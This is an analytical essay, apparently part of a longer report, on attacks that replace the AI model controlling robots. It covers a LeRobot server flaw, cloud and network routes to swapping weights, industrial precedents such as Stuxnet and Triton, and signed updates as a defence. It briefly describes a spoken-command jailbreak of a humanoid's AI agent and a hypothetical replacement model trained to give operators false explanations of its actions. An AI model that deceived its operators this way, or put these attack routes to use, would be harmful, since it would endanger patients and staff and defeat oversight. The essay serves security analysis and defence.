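Even that score leaves out the robot's movements. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* rates the damage to the vulnerable computer as serious and lists none to other systems that depend on it. This may be reasonable for a general rating, because a policy server in a laboratory might be connected to a simulator. In a hospital, the flaw could affect every robot arm the server controls.

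Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck, the security company that published the advisory, confirmed the flaw on version 0.4.3. According to The Hacker News, another researcher had already reported it in December 2025. The LeRobot team acknowledged the risk in January, saying that this part of the code was experimental and needed an almost complete rewrite. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said LeRobot had mainly been a tool for research and prototypes, so the security of deployed robots had not been a strong focus.

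Palma's explanation is reasonable for a research group, which can keep its server on a closed network. But the same software may move from the laboratory to a working robot without anyone rechecking the assumption that everyone on the network can be trusted. Lobstein also pointed out that Hugging Face had itself created Safetensors, a format for storing weights that avoids the dangers of pickle. Storing the model safely gave little protection here, because the danger was in the messages the server accepted.

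It is unclear whether version 0.6.0 fixed the flaw. VulnCheck said in its advisory that a fix was planned for that version, which Hugging Face released on 7 July 2026. The release announcement mentions hundreds of bug fixes but not this vulnerability. OSV's entry, last modified on 16 July, still lists 0.5.1 as the last affected version and does not list a fixed one. The entry is consistent with a fix in 0.6.0, but an operator would need to check the code or the detailed release notes before relying on that.

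Some users also have a reason not to upgrade. LeRobot 0.6.0 replaced GR00T N1.5, a robot model from Nvidia, with a newer version. According to the announcement, anyone who still needs N1.5 should stay on LeRobot 0.5.1, which has the flaw. A hospital that had spent months testing its robots with N1.5 might sensibly hesitate to change the model, and would then have to protect the server another way, such as by keeping it off any network that strangers can reach.

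The Hacker News lists corrupted models, stolen credentials and effects on connected robots among the possible consequences of the flaw, but it reports no case in which someone used the flaw to replace a robot's model. Stolen credentials could open other routes. If a policy server holds the password for an account on the model repository, an attack that began with the few robots on that server could spread to every robot that downloads from the account.

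The number of robots an attacker could affect through one server depends on how the hospital divides its fleet among servers. *Towards Agentic Robots* gives a figure of about twenty robots per GPU for one system. At that ratio, the hospital would need about 250 GPUs for 5,000 robots, and replacing the model on one GPU would affect twenty of them. But if all 250 GPUs load the weights from one shared folder, an attacker who changes the file there reaches the whole fleet as the servers restart.

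Restarting a LeRobot server clears the model from its memory, and the next robot to connect specifies again which model to load. This removes a model that the attacker placed only in memory. If the attacker changed the weights stored under the approved name, the server will load the changed weights again. Restarting the robot would not change the server's stored files either.

Staff might notice a pause when the server changes models. Trossen Robotics warns that large VLAs take one or two minutes to load before the first action. But an ordinary reconnection causes the same delay, so a pause is weak evidence of an attack.

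An attacker might also redirect the robot without touching the approved server. LeRobot's client stores the server's address as a setting, and changing it could connect the robot to a machine the attacker owns. The approved server would still hold the approved weights, and its administrator would find nothing wrong except that the robot no longer connected. The new address would survive a restart if the attacker had saved it in the robot's configuration. A robot that verified the server's identity would refuse the connection.

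An attacker on the network between the robot and the approved server could also replace the model without changing any setting or file in the hospital. If the attacker discards all the server's answers and substitutes those of another model, that other model effectively controls the robot. If the attacker alters only an occasional action on its way to the arm, the approved model is still in control most of the time, and the attack belongs with those that bypass the model. Encryption with authentication at both ends protects against both attacks, as long as neither end has been compromised.

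### The cloud service that answers under a model's name

With a cloud service, the hospital gives up control of the server as well. The robot sends a request that includes a model's name, and the provider decides which weights to run for that name. Some names refer to a fixed version and others to the provider's latest, so the model can change without anyone at the hospital doing anything. Automatic updates are convenient for a chatbot, but a robot whose arm has passed months of safety tests needs a fixed version, and the hospital depends on the provider to keep its promise not to change it.

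An outsider would have to break into the provider's systems to change the weights behind a model's name, which is likely to be harder than breaking into a hospital. The change would affect every customer's robots that use that name. An employee of the provider might already have the necessary access. The provider could also add an attacker's model by accident, as happened in Unit 42's test, where the cloud catalogues relied on names in somebody else's repository.

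The hospital's account with the provider is an easier target. An attacker who controls it may be able to select a different model for the whole fleet, or rewrite the standing instructions if the hospital stores them there. If the attacker rewrote only the instructions, the provider would still be running the approved weights and could truthfully tell the hospital so. This would still be a disembodiment attack if it let the attacker choose what the robots did.

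Restarting a robot, or even reinstalling its software, does not undo a change made in the cloud, because the robot will send its next request to the same service under the same name. The hospital would have to restore the account's settings, move to another service or switch the robots to a model it runs itself. It can run its own model only if it has kept a copy of a suitable one and has computers able to run it.

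## Has control software in physical machines been replaced before?

Attackers have altered the control software of physical machines without changing the hardware at least twice, at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran and at a refinery in Saudi Arabia. Security researchers have done similar things to a car and several robots. None of these cases involved replacing an AI model, so none is a disembodiment attack in the full sense, but they are the best available evidence of how one might be discovered.

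### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that altered industrial controllers, the small computers that read a plant's sensors and operate its valves and motors. Its target was Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes Stuxnet's final goal as making the controllers work as the attacker intended and hiding the changes from the equipment's operators.

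The plant enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks on them. The earlier one altered the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. The malware sat between the controller's original program and the plant's sensors and valves. Most of the time it passed the signals through, and the plant ran as usual. When an attack began, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators' screens and the alarm software showed a normal plant. The original program kept running on the same false readings, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The malware then closed valves to raise the pressure. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* confirms the replay of normal values.

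The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors. It suspended the original program for up to an hour. That program normally updated the speed readings in the controller's memory, so any screen that used them would have kept showing the last normal speed. The attack did not replay recorded readings, although Langner says almost every publication on Stuxnet claims that it did.

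In both attacks, Iran's centrifuges, motors and controllers stayed in place. The original program also remained, so "replaced" is slightly too strong. But the attackers controlled what the machines did, even during the weeks when they let the plant run normally.

Stuxnet took years to discover. Someone submitted a sample of the early version to VirusTotal, a shared virus-scanning service, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it. In 2010, VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, came across the later version. Langner argues that this version was easier to spot because it carried many more tools for breaking into Windows computers. If he is right, people found Stuxnet through its delivery software rather than through the altered controllers.

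The centrifuges' poor reliability also helped to hide the attack. They broke so often that Iran had designed the plant to keep running while engineers replaced them. It was therefore normal for the control-room display to show a few failed centrifuges. A hospital whose robots often drop things or stop in corridors would also have difficulty noticing an attack, because staff would already have an explanation for odd behaviour.

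It is still unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, over a tenth of the peak number installed, in late 2009 or early 2010. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not confirm that the plant used the motor-speed equipment that the malware looked for. The top speed in the code was close to the maximum a rotor could withstand, but the attack may have ended before the motors reached it. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months.

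Iranian President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, but Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of the country's atomic energy organisation, said staff had found the virus before it could do harm.

### Triton

The Triton malware altered a plant's safety system. Refineries and chemical plants have separate safety controllers, which shut the process down if temperatures or pressures become dangerous. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes attacks in June and August 2017 on Schneider Electric safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh, in Saudi Arabia.

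Accounts differ slightly on what the malware changed. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, says it added code to the firmware in the controller's memory, which let an attacker run other code there on demand. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the industrial security company Dragos, describes it as replacing the controller's logic. The accounts are compatible, since an attacker could have used the added code to install new logic. Dragos did not have the files meant to contain that logic, so it could not tell what the safety system would have done. The controllers' hardware and the equipment they protected stayed the same.

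Each controller had three processors that ran the same logic and voted on every output. If one processor's output differed from the other two, the controller took that processor out of service. This protects well against a single faulty processor, but it would not help if an attacker loaded the same harmful logic onto all three.

Bugs in the Triton malware led to its discovery. The malware first caused a shutdown in June, which was blamed on a mechanical glitch, according to Strategic Finance's *Essentially Different*. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency systems took part of the plant offline. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, according to an extract in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. The FBI says the bugs led several safety controllers to detect an anomaly and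 put the plant into a safe state. E&E News reported that investigators could not at first rule out a malicious insider, and then found the Triton files along with other malware.

The known harm was the two shutdowns, but the attackers may have wanted much worse. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian research institute. The indictment alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while it appeared to be operating normally. The material the department published does not show that a court has tested this allegation. The risk did not end when the plant restarted. Julian Gutmanis, one of the investigators, recalled that "we couldn't rely on the integrity of the safety systems", according to an interview summary by WaterISAC, a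 security group for water utilities. The FBI says the attackers later got back into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

Triton is a reason to be cautious about relying on a robot's safety envelope. If the envelope is software that can be changed over a network, an attacker might replace it along with the operating model.

The controllers had a key switch that could have prevented the change. Its "run" position blocked changes to their logic, but Dragos found that the plant had left it in the "program" position. A similar switch on a robot would make it much harder to replace the model remotely. But someone would have to visit all 5,000 hospital robots for every approved update, so the hospital might well be tempted to leave its switches in the position that allows changes too.

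### A car and an industrial arm

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, drove it on a highway. They had rewritten the firmware of a chip in the entertainment system that could pass messages to the rest of the car. They left the engine, the brakes and the computers that controlled them unchanged.

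Greenberg had agreed to the test, so nobody had to discover the attack, but he did not know exactly what the researchers would do. They disabled the Jeep's transmission on the highway. Later, away from traffic, they disabled its brakes, and it slid into a ditch. Nobody was hurt. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

The Jeep research combined a replacement with a takeover. The new firmware let the researchers send commands to the car, but they chose each action themselves. In a robot, this would count as bypassing the operating model.

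*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta et al., 2017) came closer to a robot's own control logic. It showed that an attacker could alter the settings and programs that governed the movements of an industrial arm made by ABB, without changing the arm, motors or joint sensors. The attacker could also change the status that the controller displayed to its operator, who might then stand next to an arm that the display wrongly showed as safe to approach.

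The team did this work in a laboratory and reported the flaws to ABB, so the attack had no victim to notice it and did no harm. One danger they described was a small error in the arm's movements that could produce faulty parts without any obvious sign of trouble. The attack replaced part of the arm's control logic and is probably the nearest precedent for a disembodiment attack on a robot. However, the arm had no AI model. It followed programs written by engineers, and an attacker would have had to work out each harmful change in advance.

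### Demonstrations on robots

IOActive, a security company, assessed more than a dozen robots in 2017 and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. Its researchers remotely disabled safety features on arms from Universal Robots, which are designed to work beside people without a cage. Fortune's *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017) quotes their warning that the arms have enough force to fracture a skull even at low speed. They also released a video in which NAO, a small humanoid, laughed and stabbed a tomato with a screwdriver. These demonstrations were takeovers, and although disabling the safety features changed the arm's software, it removed limits without supplying a new controller.

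In 2018, IOActive demonstrated ransomware on NAO and on Pepper, a larger humanoid from the same manufacturer. According to the company's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), the malware disrupted the robots' work and disabled their factory reset. It altered the robots' software, and without the reset, owners lost their usual way of restoring it. An attacker who had replaced a robot's model would also want to prevent the owner from restoring the original. But the ransomware was meant to make the robots unusable until someone paid, not to replace the software that controlled them.

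Akerbeltz was a similar demonstration for industrial robots. Researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, presented it in 2019 as the first known ransomware for such robots and tested it on a Universal Robots arm. It too took over the robot and kept the owner from using it. A stopped arm is easy to notice, and a ransom demand is meant to be seen, whereas a disembodiment attack works best if the robot seems normal.

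The most recent of these demonstrations did involve a robot with an AI agent. At an event in Shanghai in 2025, researchers from Darknavy, a Chinese security group, hijacked a humanoid and had it strike a mannequin. iHLS's *This Robot Attack Didn’t Need the Internet in Order to Spread* gives a second-hand account of what appears to be the same demonstration, without naming the group. The researchers used spoken commands to get past the restrictions on the robot's AI agent and took full control. They then used the robot to infect a second one, which was not connected to any network, over a short-range wireless link.

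This takeover began by tricking the approved model. Infecting the second robot must have changed something in its software, and an attacker with that much control could perhaps have changed the model too, as with UniPwn. But iHLS describes attackers giving orders to hijacked robots and gives no indication that they installed a different model.

IOActive's 2026 article also describes a newer study, in which IOActive and Alias Robotics tested a robotic lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. An AI security-testing system, guided by people and given only each product's name and access to it, found 38 vulnerabilities. The window cleaner accepted new firmware without checking who had made it. Every lawnmower in the fleet used the same password. From the lawnmower they tested, the researchers reached a central server through which they could have commanded 267 robots.

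IOActive concludes that attacking a robot no longer takes specialist knowledge. The company sells security assessments, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and three consumer products are a small sample. The findings do support the narrower claim that some manufacturers still sell robots whose firmware an outsider could replace.

### Has it happened outside a laboratory?

None of these cases is a confirmed replacement of the AI model in a working robot. Stuxnet and Triton attacked plant controllers, and the home robot vacuums whose servers mistook a stranger for their owner kept the same software. *SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) reviewed 89 studies and reported that, as of August 2025, no major, publicly documented cyberattack had targeted humanoid robots. That finding does not cover later attacks or other kinds of robot.

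Even a complete lack of public reports of replaced robot models would be weak evidence that nobody had tried to replace one. To recognise a replaced model, an owner needs a trustworthy record of which model the robot was running, and probably few robots keep one. The version label in the hospital's fleet software is not such a record.

If each replacement had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 36% chance that none of twenty replacements had. The 5% is invented, but the history of Stuxnet and Triton makes a low figure plausible. Both targets were important industrial sites with engineers on duty. Even so, the engineers at Natanz didn't recognise that their controllers had been altered, and those at Petro Rabigh misread the first shutdown. A hospital would have less reason to investigate a delivery robot that took a wrong turn.

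There are also good reasons to think such attacks have been rare. Robots controlled by large AI models are recent, and few of them do work that an attacker would care about. A criminal who wants money can lock the robot and demand a ransom, and one who wants a single harmful movement may be able to command the motors directly. Both are simpler than preparing a model that fits the robot. The lack of known cases could be due to few attempts, poor detection or both, and there is not enough public evidence to tell which.

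### How far the comparison goes

The precedents are most useful for understanding why people keep trusting a machine after its software has been replaced. The equipment at both plants looked the same as it had the day before, and staff had no reason to suspect that its logic had changed. When something went wrong, a mechanical fault was the natural explanation. The same would be true of robot 2117.

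False readings are another close parallel between past attacks and disembodiment attacks. They can take little work to produce, as in Stuxnet's later attack, because a display keeps showing an old value if nothing updates it. The version label on the hospital's fleet console could mislead staff in the same way.

But a robot's malfunctions are harder to hide than a centrifuge's. Operators at Natanz relied on screens to know what was happening inside sealed machines, although Langner suspects they could have heard the rotors slow down if they had taken off their ear protection. A robot works in front of people, who would see its arm knock over a tray even if its status messages were false. An attacker would therefore have to choose actions that look like ordinary work.

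An attack on robots might also spread further than the precedents suggest. Dragos points out that each plant's safety system is unique, even when the equipment comes from the same manufacturer, so adapting Triton to another plant would take a lot of work. Stuxnet's developers also needed detailed knowledge of one plant's valves and sensors. The hospital's 5,000 robots share one design, so a replacement model that works on one should work on the rest. The attacker would also need less planning for each building, because a VLA interprets images from the robot's cameras.

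The comparison is weakest when investigators try to find out what an attacker wanted. They can read controller code line by line, though O Murchu (2010) noted in *Stuxnet* that the malware's hundreds of lines of controller code were difficult to understand without knowing what was connected to the controller. Once Langner had matched the code to the plant, he could infer much about the attackers' aims. The earlier attack monitored the centrifuges closely so that it could stop before they failed in large numbers, and he concluded that the attackers probably wanted to wear out the rotors without revealing themselves.

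An investigator who recovered the replacement weights from robot 2117 would have 7 billion numbers, and nobody could read them and find an instruction to take morphine to the loading bay. She could run the model on test scenes and watch what it did, but she might never try a scene in which it would take the morphine.

People can detect a change to a model's weights without being able to interpret them. After the Triton attack, Schneider Electric analysed data from customers' controllers and reported whether the malware was present in each one, according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*. A hospital could similarly compare a robot's weights with the approved copy to find any difference.

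It is hard to get a trustworthy copy of what a robot is actually running. In the case of the Triton malware, US officials warned that their published rule for recognising its files could not run on the safety controller itself, and that the files might not be present on the workstations where the rule could run (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, 2018).

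## Why do robots run by language models raise the stakes?

The plant controllers that Stuxnet and Triton altered each did one job, and the attackers had to study that job before they could corrupt it. A robot run by a large model may do hundreds of jobs with one set of weights. The model is often built from one that handles text and images, so people can direct it in ordinary words. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes a VLA of this kind from the American company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters, and its largest part began as Google's Gemma 3. Models like this could make a disembodiment attack easier to prepare and more damaging, though there is a reasonable objection to each argument for this.

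### One model for many tasks

When one general model controls all of a robot's tasks, an attacker who replaces it changes how the robot does every one of them. If the robot had a separate program for each task, replacing the program for stacking boxes would change only how it stacks boxes. Google DeepMind tested one general model, its vision-language-action model Gemini Robotics 2.5, on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs and handling liquids with a pipette, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026).

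A general model also means the attacker doesn't have to program each harmful act. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on recordings of robots putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, then asked it to do the opposite. It followed the new instruction much more reliably than the company's earlier models. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked, but a person could talk it through loading the fryer one step at a time. The team used such spoken steps to train a planner, without recording any new movements, and the robot could then do tasks like this without help. Someone who controlled a robot's model could teach it to steal from a store cupboard in much the same way.

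This breadth comes with lower reliability. π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, similarly said developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and a broad range of tasks.

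The robot's body also limits what any model can do with it. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) point out that a hacked robot vacuum could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Robot 2117 is in between, since it can carry, drop and hit things but cannot climb stairs.

### One model for many bodies

An attacker would once have needed a different controller for each kind of robot, but Google DeepMind's models show how quickly that is changing. *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025) described a model that needed further training for each new body. After that training, the model completed an average of 63% of its tasks on a two-armed Franka robot.

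*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) followed about seven months later. It used one set of weights to control the two-armed ALOHA and Franka robots and the humanoid Apollo. The team trained the model on data from all three and added a method called Motion Transfer, which is meant to help it find what their movements have in common. They then tested each robot on tasks for which the training data came only from another robot. Models trained on a single robot's data did badly, and the combined model did much better. ALOHA and the Franka could each do tasks recorded only on the other. Apollo also performed skills recorded only on other robots, but Motion Transfer helped it less, perhaps because its body was so different.

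In 2026, Ai and colleagues tested a harder skill, folding shirts. They had recorded people folding laundry with a light two-armed robot, but they tested π0.7 on two UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators who controlled the same arms remotely, and were trying the task on them for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The people operating the lighter robot had often tilted the gripper to grasp the cloth, but π0.7 grasped it vertically, which suited the bigger arms.

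The training data for both systems included the target robot doing other tasks, so these tests don't show that a model can control a robot it wasn't trained on. The same is true of *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), which tested transfer between two related arms, Piper and Piper-X. HoloBrain also receives a file describing the robot's joints, because the two arms produce inputs of the same size and the model could not distinguish them by size alone. Manufacturers often publish such files for developers, so an attacker could probably get one.

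*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) presents a model that specifies how the hand should move relative to the camera instead of how each joint should turn, so in principle the same instructions work for arms with different joints. In simulation, the team trained the model to do a set of tasks with one make of arm and tested it on the same tasks with three others. But they kept the cameras in the same positions and lined up the hands at the start, and an attacker could not count on either condition.

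The main reason for doubt is that robots with different shapes, sensors and controls often need entirely different strategies for the same task. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) calls transfer without further training "extremely difficult" in such cases. But a little further training may be enough. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that a version of the model designed to run on the robot itself adapts to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. This is the developer's own claim, and the attacker would still need access to a similar robot to record the examples.

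Transfer between different bodies would matter little to someone attacking only the hospital's fleet, because its robots all have the same body. It would matter much more to someone who wanted to take over delivery robots, warehouse arms and humanoids from several manufacturers, because it would reduce how much they had to learn about each machine, though they would still have to learn something.

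### Weights that nobody can read

Nobody can tell what an attacker wants by inspecting a model's weights, and even the model's developers may not know everything it can do. Ai and colleagues had all of π0.7's training data but still found it hard to say which tasks were new to the model, because the dataset was so large that related skills might appear somewhere in it. An investigator with only the weights from robot 2117 would know far less about what that model could do.

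*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a review of risks and policy, lists poor transparency among the social risks of AI-controlled machines. It gives the example of a self-driving car that suddenly changes lanes. People need to know what the car planned and why. Some robot models now provide part of this information. Gemini Robotics 1.5 can write out its next step in words before the robot moves, and its developers report that this helps people predict what the robot will do. When a water bottle slipped from a humanoid's right hand, the model's next line of text was an instruction to pick it up with the left.

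A replacement model would write its own explanations of the robot's actions, so an attacker could train it to write "deliver the box to ward 4" while it drove the robot to the loading bay. Operators who trusted these explanations might then be slower to notice the problem than if they had watched only the robot's movements.

A hospital can detect a changed model file by comparing it with the approved copy, even though the weights are hard to read. This difficulty is therefore a weaker reason to worry about replacement than it may seem. It causes more trouble later, when someone has to work out what the attacker intended and whether the robots have already done it. It also makes a new model harder to judge before approval.

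### Models that change often and run elsewhere

Robot models are improving quickly, so robot owners have good reason to replace them. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks, replaced a version released only in April 2026. Google DeepMind announced ER 2 on 30 July, along with the vision-language-action model Gemini Robotics 2. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the model of that name 103 days later, on 10 November.

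If the hospital installed a new model that often, its fleet would go through almost 18,000 approved replacements a year. Staff would get used to changes in the robots' behavior. The hospital would also have to maintain a channel that could replace every model, and an attacker could try to use it.

A hospital could test one release and keep it for years, as owners of safety-critical machines often do, but it would then miss improvements and perhaps security fixes. Frequent updates can also help after an attack, because an organisation that replaces models every few months has practice at restoring them.

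Some of these models also run outside the robot, where the owner cannot inspect them. UA.News, again citing Ars Technica, reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a demonstration in which ER 2, available to developers through an online service, directed a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot to fetch a snack. An attacker can replace a model without touching the robot, for example through a policy server or a cloud account. Running the model remotely is partly a design choice, since Google DeepMind also offers a smaller VLA that works without a network connection.

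### Five robots a year, or all 5,000 at once

When robots receive general models through one channel, many small losses can also become one large loss. Suppose that each of the hospital's 5,000 robots independently has a 0.001 chance per year of having its model replaced. The probabilities in this example are invented. The hospital should expect to lose 5,000 × 0.001 = 5 robots a year. The number will vary, but it would exceed 15 in fewer than one year in 10,000.

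If an attacker can reach the robots only through a shared update channel with the same 0.001 chance of compromise per year, the expected loss is still 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 robots a year. But the hospital loses no robots in most years and, on average once every 1,000 years, loses all 5,000 together.

The two cases lose the same number of robots on average but could cause very different amounts of harm. Porters can do the work of five missing robots while engineers repair them, but there may not be enough porters or engineers for 5,000. Suppose, as a rough model, that harm rises with the square of the number of robots lost in a year. The average yearly harm is then about 30 units with independent failures and 25,000 with the shared channel. The channel would have to be more than 800 times less likely to fail than a single robot for the average harm to be equal.

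The channel might be much safer than a single robot, because the manufacturer can pay specialists to protect one channel, whereas nobody can guard 5,000 robots as carefully. But an attacker would put far more effort into a target that controlled the whole fleet. The hospital could divide the robots among ten separate channels of 500 each. With the same chance of compromise per channel, it would still expect to lose five robots a year, but the harm on the same scale would fall to about 2,500 units. This works only if the ten channels don't share a password or some other weakness.

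Whole fleets can fail together without language models, as the Jeep recall and the secret key shared by Unitree's robots showed. Even robots that technicians update one at a time may have the same flaw, so it is too optimistic to assume that they would fail independently. A general model adds to the danger because the attacker would not have to steer the robots after installing it.

### Something to install

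An attacker needs a model that can control the robot. Training one from scratch would take a lot of recorded movement, which is expensive to collect. Developers who publish their models' weights save the attacker most of that work. devtake, a site for software developers, lists Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T as open-weight robot models, which anyone can download and train further. It contrasts them with Google's Gemini models, whose weights are not public.

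Someone with a copy of a model's weights could train the model to stop refusing requests and teach it the hospital's corridors without the developer knowing. A robot that already runs a 7-billion-parameter model should have enough memory for one like π0.7. A small robot with a weak computer is harder to misuse this way, so Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving robots no more processing power than their tasks require.

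Open weights make an attack easier, but withholding the weights of new models would not remove the danger. If robot 2117 stores its own model, an attacker who can replace the file can probably copy it first, and the copy will already work with the robot's body. An attack on the hospital fleet may therefore not depend on open weights. They matter more when the approved model runs in the cloud or when the attacker cannot read the stored file. Open weights also allow hospitals to run models on their own machines and researchers to study how such attacks work.

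### How capable are the robots now?

Current robots fail often enough to frustrate their owners, and they would frustrate attackers too. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists success rates that Google DeepMind published for its July 2026 model:

| Robot | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Apollo humanoid with Inspire hands | Picking up objects from a shelf, 76.3%; from a table, 68.4%; from the floor, 45.7% |
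| Apollo humanoid with Sharpa hands | Unscrewing a light bulb, 92%; closing a rubbish bag, 44%; sealing a ziplock bag, 40%; screwing in a bulb, 36%; using a dustpan, 32% |
| Franka Duo arms with grippers | Inserting parts precisely, 89.6%; sorting tools into sets, 78.9%; general picking and placing, 74.2% |

Low reliability protects a single target better than it protects a whole hospital group. Failures add up over a long task. If a theft took five steps and a robot had an 80% chance of completing each, it would finish only about 33% of the time. An attacker who sent one robot to steal a particular box would probably fail, but one who gave the same task to all 5,000 robots could expect more than 1,600 of them to succeed.

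Some harmful acts may also be easier than useful ones. Apollo removed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. One pair of tasks can't prove a general rule, but the result fits the everyday experience that taking things apart is easier than putting them together. An attacker who only wanted to block a corridor would need hardly any dexterity.

The newer model did better in a factory. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2 robots took metal brackets from bins and arranged them in trays for each car. The company says they succeeded 96% of the time with Gemini Robotics 2.5, but nobody outside it has verified the figure. Although the model is general, the robots had needed a few weeks of extra training for this job.

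Even robots that succeeded 96% of the time would make enough ordinary errors to hide an attack, as routine centrifuge breakdowns helped hide the sabotage at Natanz. At that rate, a fleet of 5,000 hospital robots making 50 deliveries each per day would fail at 10,000 deliveries a day.

The number of robots that an attacker could reach in this way is probably still small. Gemini Robotics 2.5 is available only to Google's partners and has no date for general release. The Next Web reported in its coverage of the July model that more than 100 testers had access. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claims that the model can control robots of any shape or size, but that doesn't mean many robots use it. The pilot at the two plants appears to have been far smaller than a hospital fleet of 5,000 robots would be.

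The speed and force limits in a robot's safety envelope are another reason for less concern, as long as the attacker cannot change them too. But developers are moving some safety functions into the models themselves. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect people nearby and stop the robot if someone comes too close. If a hospital relied on such a function, an attacker who replaced the planning model would remove it. In a system with two models, replacing only the VLA would leave the planner's checks in place.

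### What RAND and the emerging-risks paper conclude

Vermeer and colleagues come closest to describing a disembodiment attack. They warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", and that an attacker could exploit one vulnerability that many robots share. They consider general-purpose robots riskier than specialised ones because a hijacker could do more with them. Their worst case is a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which drones and ground vehicles carry explosives to fuel tanks while other vehicles block the roads.

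They still expect the benefits of capable robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts, and they think that applying existing security practices properly could reduce those risks. They recommend designing robots for safety from the start, favouring specialised machines, requiring minimum levels of security and banning only the most dangerous combinations of abilities. One of their example policies would allow software updates only while a robot is plugged into an authorised charging station. That would block some wireless attacks, but the station could still deliver a bad model if an attacker controlled the update service behind it.

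The paper's argument rests on trends and imagined scenarios, and it reports no experiments or probabilities. The most serious scenarios assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and the paper acknowledges that experts disagree about when it might arrive. Its count of robots combines mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones, whatever software they run, so it greatly overstates how many machines an attacker could control today by replacing a vision-language-action model (VLA). The hospital example assumes much less: a model that can do deliveries, a shared way to install it, and an attacker who gains access.

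Perlo and colleagues cover a wider range of harms, which they divide into physical, informational, economic and social risks. When discussing deliberate physical harm, they focus on jailbreaks and cite experiments in which robots inherited their language models' vulnerability to these attacks. They conclude that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not adequately cover machines that act with high autonomy and keep learning. They recommend mandatory testing and certification, and clearer rules on who is liable for harm.

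They base these conclusions on published research and a comparison of policies in the US, the EU and the UK. This is good evidence that the rules have gaps, but it cannot show how often anyone will exploit them. Their evidence on jailbreaks also concerns approved models that people have tricked, rather than replacement models. A certificate for robot 2117 would describe the model examiners tested, and it would stay in the hospital's files even after an attacker installed a different model.

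## How far do signed model updates protect a robot?

A robot's certificate would be more useful if the robot could check that its installed model was the one the examiners tested. Signed updates make that check possible. The manufacturer attaches a cryptographic signature to the model, and the robot refuses to install a model without a valid signature. This works well against attackers who change the files in transit, but does little against attackers inside the manufacturer, because the manufacturer may sign their changes too.

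### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the file is a one-line prompt or 14 GB of weights. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. If the hospital had the correct fingerprint for robot 2117's weights, it could detect any change by computing the fingerprint again and comparing the two.

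An attacker who can change a model's weights can often also change the stored fingerprint used to check them. A digital signature lets the robot detect a changed fingerprint. The manufacturer signs the original fingerprint with a private key that it keeps secret, and every robot carries the matching public key to check the signature. An attacker who takes a robot apart and copies its public key still cannot sign a new fingerprint, because signing requires the private key.

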